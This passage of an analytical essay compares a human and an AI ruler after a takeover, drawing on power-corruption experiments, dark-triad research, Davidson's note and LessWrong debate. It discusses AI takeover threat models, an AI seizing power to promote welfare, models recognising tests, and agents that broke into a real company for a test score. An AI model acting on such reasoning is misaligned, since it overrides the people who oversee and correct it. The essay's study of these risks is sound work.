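| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Bendahan and colleagues conclude that power corrupts, but leaders might have behaved this way even if power had not changed them. The fourth option offered three times as much extra money. The researchers also kept the followers' total loss the same however many there were, so when a leader took the extra 50 points, a single follower lost 60 but three followers lost only 20 each. Someone who wouldn't take $60 from one colleague might take $20 from each of three without having been corrupted by power.

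In the second experiment, 168 leaders each made 15 decisions. Beforehand, the researchers asked all participants what a responsible leader should do, and only 3 per cent chose the harmful option. All leaders began with one follower. After five decisions, 72 randomly chosen leaders received two more followers, and after another five they could also choose the very harmful option. Among leaders who had not endorsed the harmful option beforehand, 47 per cent of those whose power stayed the same avoided harmful choices throughout the last ten decisions, compared with 19 per cent of those who gained power.

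Gaining power made leaders more likely to break their own rule, although more than half broke it even without gaining any. Most of the increase came when the very harmful option appeared. The increase after leaders received more followers was smaller and could have been due to chance. Leaders who scored high on an honesty test behaved better at the start, but their honesty did not detectably reduce the effect of power on them. The effect was larger in leaders with high testosterone.

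*Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), by Katherine DeCelles and her co-authors, found that good character protects people from being corrupted by power. It measured "moral identity", which is how important qualities such as being caring, fair and generous are to someone's sense of self. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts* describes an experiment with 102 undergraduates. Some wrote about a time when they had felt powerful, and others about an ordinary day. Each could then take up to ten points from a shared pool of 500. Taking more points gave them a better chance of winning $100 in a lottery, but if the group took too many, there would be no lottery.

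Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about power, students with a weak moral identity took 7.5 and those with a strong one took about 5.5. In a group with equal numbers of each, feeling powerful would not have changed the average. A survey of 173 working adults showed a similar pattern. Assertive people were more likely than passive people to admit having cheated their employer in the past week if they had a weak moral identity, and less likely if they had a strong one.

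These results don't strictly contradict those of Bendahan and colleagues, because DeCelles's students only felt powerful. The ones who had written about power could take no more points than anyone else, whereas some leaders in Bendahan's dictator games gained real power over other people's money. The honest leaders behaved better to begin with, but gaining power seems to have affected them about as much as it affected the others.

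### How far to trust the experiments

Social psychology has had serious trouble with fraud and failed replications. *What can we learn from many labs replications?* recounts how the Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel was found in 2011 to have committed fraud that affected more than 50 publications. Stapel co-wrote a well-known paper on power and hypocrisy. *Notes on the Psychology of Power* warns readers about it, but adds that the paper's lead author says a committee cleared it. Noba's *The Replication Crisis in Psychology* reports that when researchers retested social psychology findings from a leading journal, which had also published Kipnis, only 23 per cent held up.

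The most famous experiment on power is among the least trustworthy. In 1971, Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned students to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford University. He ended the experiment after six days because the guards were abusing the prisoners. But recordings show one of his staff urging a reluctant guard to be tougher, so some guards may have been doing what they thought Zimbardo wanted.

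Meta-analyses pool the results of many studies, so one bad experiment affects them less. Zhang and Wei (2023) combined 132 samples and found that people with more power behaved less ethically, while people with more status behaved more ethically. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), which covers 813 samples and about 270,000 people, links power to more attention to rewards and less inhibited behaviour. The reduced inhibition might explain DeCelles's results, since less inhibited people act more readily on what they already want to do.

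*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) pooled 48 papers and found that temporary power had no significant effect overall on how helpful people were. But when others could see what participants did, those with power were more helpful than those without, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. When nobody could see, they seemed to be less helpful, by about a third of a standard deviation, though this could have been chance. The comparison is rough because only 23 of the 106 results came from studies that made clear whether others were watching. If the difference holds up, people with a little power behave well partly to impress others, and a ruler who didn't care what anyone thought would lack that motive.

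The stakes were also small. Leaders earned between $12 and $21 in Bendahan and colleagues' first experiment, and between $35 and $98 in the second. Nobody could order an arrest, and the researchers could have stopped the experiment at any time. Most of the participants were students, and Kipnis, like Bendahan and colleagues, recruited his from business courses. We can't infer from these experiments how the same students would behave if they commanded an army.

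Some of this applies to AI better than the rest. A larger prize tempted more of the leaders, and under the threshold model it would tempt more agents of any kind. Contempt for subordinates is part of human psychology, so an AI would have it only if it had picked it up from human writing or in training.

### The kind of person who seizes power

Researchers assign power at random in experiments to separate its effects on people from the traits of people who want it. Outside the laboratory, the two are mixed together. A cruel governor may have been a decent man until his appointment, or he may have wanted the job because he was cruel. Nobody will choose the ruler of the world at random, so it matters who would seek that position.

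People who worry about this often mention the "dark triad" of narcissism, manipulativeness and callousness. Studies of workplaces and student groups suggest that these traits help people become leaders only a little. A meta-analysis by Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé (2019) found that people with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective in the role. Emily Grijalva and colleagues (2015) found that narcissists were also somewhat more likely to become leaders, apparently because they tend to be extraverted. Both correlations with becoming a leader were well below 0.3.

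Surveys of people who already hold power are harder to interpret, because power may itself make people narcissistic. A narcissistic president may not have been narcissistic when he first stood for office. Mead (2018) proposed that power corrupts by increasing narcissism, and that people with high testosterone are most at risk. Dolan (2018) reports that the research linked high testosterone to entitlement and a willingness to exploit others.

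A takeover would probably select for bad character more strongly than a promotion does. Many kind people would like to run a school or a hospital, but hardly any would agree to overthrow a government. Researchers can't measure this directly, because few people have successfully usurped power, and those who have rarely take part in studies.

### Davidson's case against a human ruler

Davidson (2025) compared the two kinds of ruler in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, published a few months before the report he co-wrote on AI-enabled coups. He leaned towards thinking that a human would be worse, though he called his argument a rough note and was not very confident in it.

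Davidson observes that people fall far short of their own moral standards, whereas the AI models of early 2025 were patient, honest and kind. He thinks they differ because they were rewarded for different things. Evolution favoured people who were selfish whenever they could get away with it, and people still gain from many small selfish acts. Developers reward a model only for appearing kind and helpful. They can also watch everything it does and may be able to monitor its thinking. Parents who could do the same would find it much easier to raise an honest child.

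The comparison should be between people and AIs that would seize power, rather than typical ones, because a typical person would not seize power and a typical AI might not either. Davidson therefore asks what we could infer about each from a takeover. If an AI took over, we could infer that its training had failed, but perhaps only in part. Developers try to give an AI good values and also to make it obey the law and accept correction. A takeover would show that they had failed at the second task, but would be weaker evidence that they had failed at the first. For example, an AI might care a great deal about human welfare and seize power to promote it.

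Davidson expects that a person in sole control would be self-obsessed and have dark-triad traits. Such a person might be sadistic or vengeful, and he thinks an AI is less likely to be either. He concedes that people like this often mistreat others to get ahead, and that someone who already ruled the world would have less reason to. He also expects an AI to make fewer disastrous mistakes, although a human ruler who followed an AI's advice would avoid them too.

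Davidson's main doubt about his own argument is that he expects developers to train future models less on human judgements of kindness and more on tasks a computer can score, such as writing software. This could give a model drives to make progress every minute and use resources well, and an AI with those drives might fill the future with something of no value to anyone. The attack on Hugging Face makes this doubt more serious, because the agents in it were often considerate to one another and still broke into a real company for a test score. Davidson suggests training software-writing models in simulated companies with colleagues and customers, and sometimes checking how the models treat them.

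### Is the kindness real?

Critics of Davidson's *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* mostly disputed his assumption that the good behavior of today's models is good evidence of how an AI that could take over would behave. One reader on LessWrong thought the argument holds if alignment turns out to be easy but not if it is hard. This reader expected developers to train models more on results, which would make alignment harder.

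Another reader objected that training can't distinguish a kind AI from a clever one with other aims. Cotra makes a similar point with her story of the child hiring a chief executive. Readers who accept this would learn almost nothing about an AI's values from a takeover, because they would already have expected those values to be bad. Byrnes would presumably agree, since he expects superintelligence to be ruthless by default.

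A defender of Davidson asked for evidence that Claude 3.5 would stop being nice if someone fooled it into believing that it controlled the world. The reader who had compared Claude to an alien in disguise expected it to go on playing the same pleasant character, but said that his worry was about much more capable systems. Researchers could run this test on each new model, but it becomes less informative as models get better at recognising tests.

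Another argument was about whether an AI's aims would be alien. Davidson thinks that the world divides naturally into concepts that people and AIs both pick up, so an AI would at least want something we could understand. A critic replied that networks trained by reinforcement learning often learn goals quite different from the intended ones. Someone pointed out that this is evidence that AIs may not want what we tell them to want, but not that we couldn't understand their goals. The critic accepted this and added that researchers can usually work out what a simple system has learned to do, such as identifying rulers instead of tumours. He expected this to become harder with more complex systems, but admitted that he was relying only on intuition.

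Davidson has the stronger argument in this exchange, but it helps him less than he might hope. People could easily understand an AI that wanted to fill the galaxy with twelve-inch rulers. But the outcome for us depends on whether its aims leave us any room, and an aim we understand may leave none.

### How much selection changes the answer

Davidson illustrated the effect of selection with a graph of two bell curves. Invented numbers can help show what the answer depends on. Suppose every agent has a score for how good its values are. People's scores average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The scores of possible AIs average 1, because developers try to make AIs kind, but have a standard deviation of 2, because we know much less about how they will turn out. The larger spread represents our uncertainty about which AI we will get, and would be there even if the AIs all turned out alike.

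Suppose that every agent with a score below −1 would seize power if it could, and no other agent would. This includes about 16 per cent of people and 16 per cent of possible AIs. The lowest 16 per cent of a bell curve lies on average 1.53 standard deviations below the mean, so people who seize power would average −1.53, and AIs that do so would average 1 − 2 × 1.53, or about −2.05. The AIs that seize power would be worse than the people who do, even though the average AI is better than the average person.

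Davidson drew his graph this way and then said it wasn't quite right, because willingness to seize power depends more on respect for law and other people's freedom than on how good an agent's long-term goals are. So suppose instead that the 16 per cent most willing to seize power do so, and that willingness has a correlation of r with bad values. The averages among those who seize power are then

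people: −1.53r  
AIs: 1 − 3.05r

With a correlation r of 0.3, people average about −0.5 and AIs about +0.1, so the AIs are better. The two are equal when 1.53r = 1, a correlation of about 0.66, and an AI ruler is worse above that.

The answer also changes if selection works differently for people and AIs. For the last two rows of the table, I select the most willing one in a million instead of the most willing 16 per cent. The average member of that smaller group is 4.95 standard deviations above the mean in willingness.

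| Who seizes power | People | AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a score below −1 | −1.53 | −2.05 |
| Most willing 16%, correlation 0.3 | −0.46 | +0.08 |
| Most willing 16%, correlation 0.66 | −1.01 | −1.01 |
| Most willing 16%, correlation 0.3 for people and 0.9 for AIs | −0.46 | −1.75 |
| Most willing one in a million people and 16% of AIs, correlation 0.3 | −1.49 | +0.08 |
| Most willing one in a million of both, correlation 0.3 | −1.49 | −1.97 |

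All of these inputs, including the scale, are invented, and small changes to them reverse the ranking. A critic who thinks that nearly every highly capable AI will have terrible values would also reject the average of 1 for possible AIs. If that average were −3, a human ruler would be better in every row. The low correlations from studies of workplace leaders are weak evidence for the second row, because studies of who becomes a manager are a poor guide to who becomes a tyrant.

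The kind of person in control would also depend on how they got it. One reader observed that if AI companies fail to protect their models from theft, the person in charge might be whoever was willing and able to steal one. If the companies protect them well, it is more likely to be someone at the company or in its country's government, who was selected in a different and perhaps gentler way. Another reader noted that people deciding whether to work on alignment should compare worlds where it only just succeeds with worlds where it only just fails. An AI that developers had very nearly aligned would probably have better values than the average misaligned one.

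### Extinction

A takeover could be terrible in several ways, and people and AIs may rank differently on each, so comparing them by a single score for good values would miss these differences.

An AI seems more likely than a person to cause human extinction. One of Davidson's critics argued that almost no competent person wants everyone dead, but many aims an AI might have would lead to extinction as a side effect. A ruler who wants love, praise or terrified obedience needs other people to be alive.

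In the LessWrong discussion, another reader replied that no one has ever had enough power to test this. Hitler protected his inner circle while he murdered millions, but like other dictators he needed followers to stay in power. The reader found it plausible that Hitler would have killed more than 95 per cent of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with something he liked better. The fact that he spared some people is therefore weak evidence of what he would have done if he hadn't needed them.

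The critic answered that most of what people want, beyond physical comfort, involves other people, and guessed that imitations would not satisfy them. The other reader expected AI companions to be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than humans, so an uncaring dictator might well prefer them. Neither had much evidence. But even a ruler who preferred artificial friends would need a reason to go to the trouble of killing everyone else. An AI that wanted the planet's surface for solar panels would already have one. I think this makes extinction the clearest case in which an AI would be worse.

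### Lasting tyranny

Davidson's critic argued that even a dreadful tyranny is far better than extinction because survivors of a human takeover might hope for things to improve, as they often have when a dictator died. That hope is weaker than it was under earlier dictators, because a ruler with advanced AI might live indefinitely. If his control was really irreversible, his subjects could only wait for him to change his mind. They would be in much the same position under an AI that kept people alive but gave them no say.

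Some readers thought a human tyranny would at least be limited in extent, because few power-hungry people care much about other galaxies. People far away might live well even if those near the ruler were miserable. Someone else replied that a ruler who wanted to live as long as physics allows would send machines to collect matter and energy from everywhere he could reach. Which view is right depends on how far the ruler's ambitions would grow once he could satisfy them. People who become rich usually find new things to want, but most don't try to own everything.

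It isn't clear whether a person or an AI in sole control would be worse. A selfish human ruler with an obedient superintelligence could make everyone else comfortable while giving up almost nothing himself, so he would need only slightly more goodwill than malice to do it. An AI with a little concern for people could do the same, but we can be less sure that it would have any.

### Deliberate cruelty

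People are probably more prone than AIs to deliberate cruelty. One reader listed reasons humans hurt each other on purpose, including revenge, envy, religious dogma, sadism and the wish to keep others in their place. An AI that wanted resources might kill a billion people to get their land, but it would gain nothing by making them suffer first.

An AI could still be cruel if it learned cruelty from human writing, or if a cruel person built it to share his hatreds. Another reader warned that partial alignment might be worse than none. An AI indifferent to people might kill them, while one that valued keeping people alive, but not their happiness, might keep them alive in awful conditions. A sadist with an AI that did exactly what he wanted could torment far more people than he could with human guards, some of whom might refuse.

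How to rank the two kinds of takeover therefore depends partly on how bad these outcomes are compared with one another. Suppose a human takeover had a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction and a 1 per cent chance of leading to endless mass torture, while for an AI takeover the chances were 50 per cent and 0.1 per cent. If torture on that scale is k times as bad as extinction, and we ignore every other outcome, the human takeover is worse when

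5 + k > 50 + 0.1k

which means when k is greater than 50. Someone who considers endless torture ten times as bad as extinction should prefer the human ruler, and someone who considers it a thousand times as bad should prefer the AI. They could agree about every probability and still disagree about which takeover to fear more.
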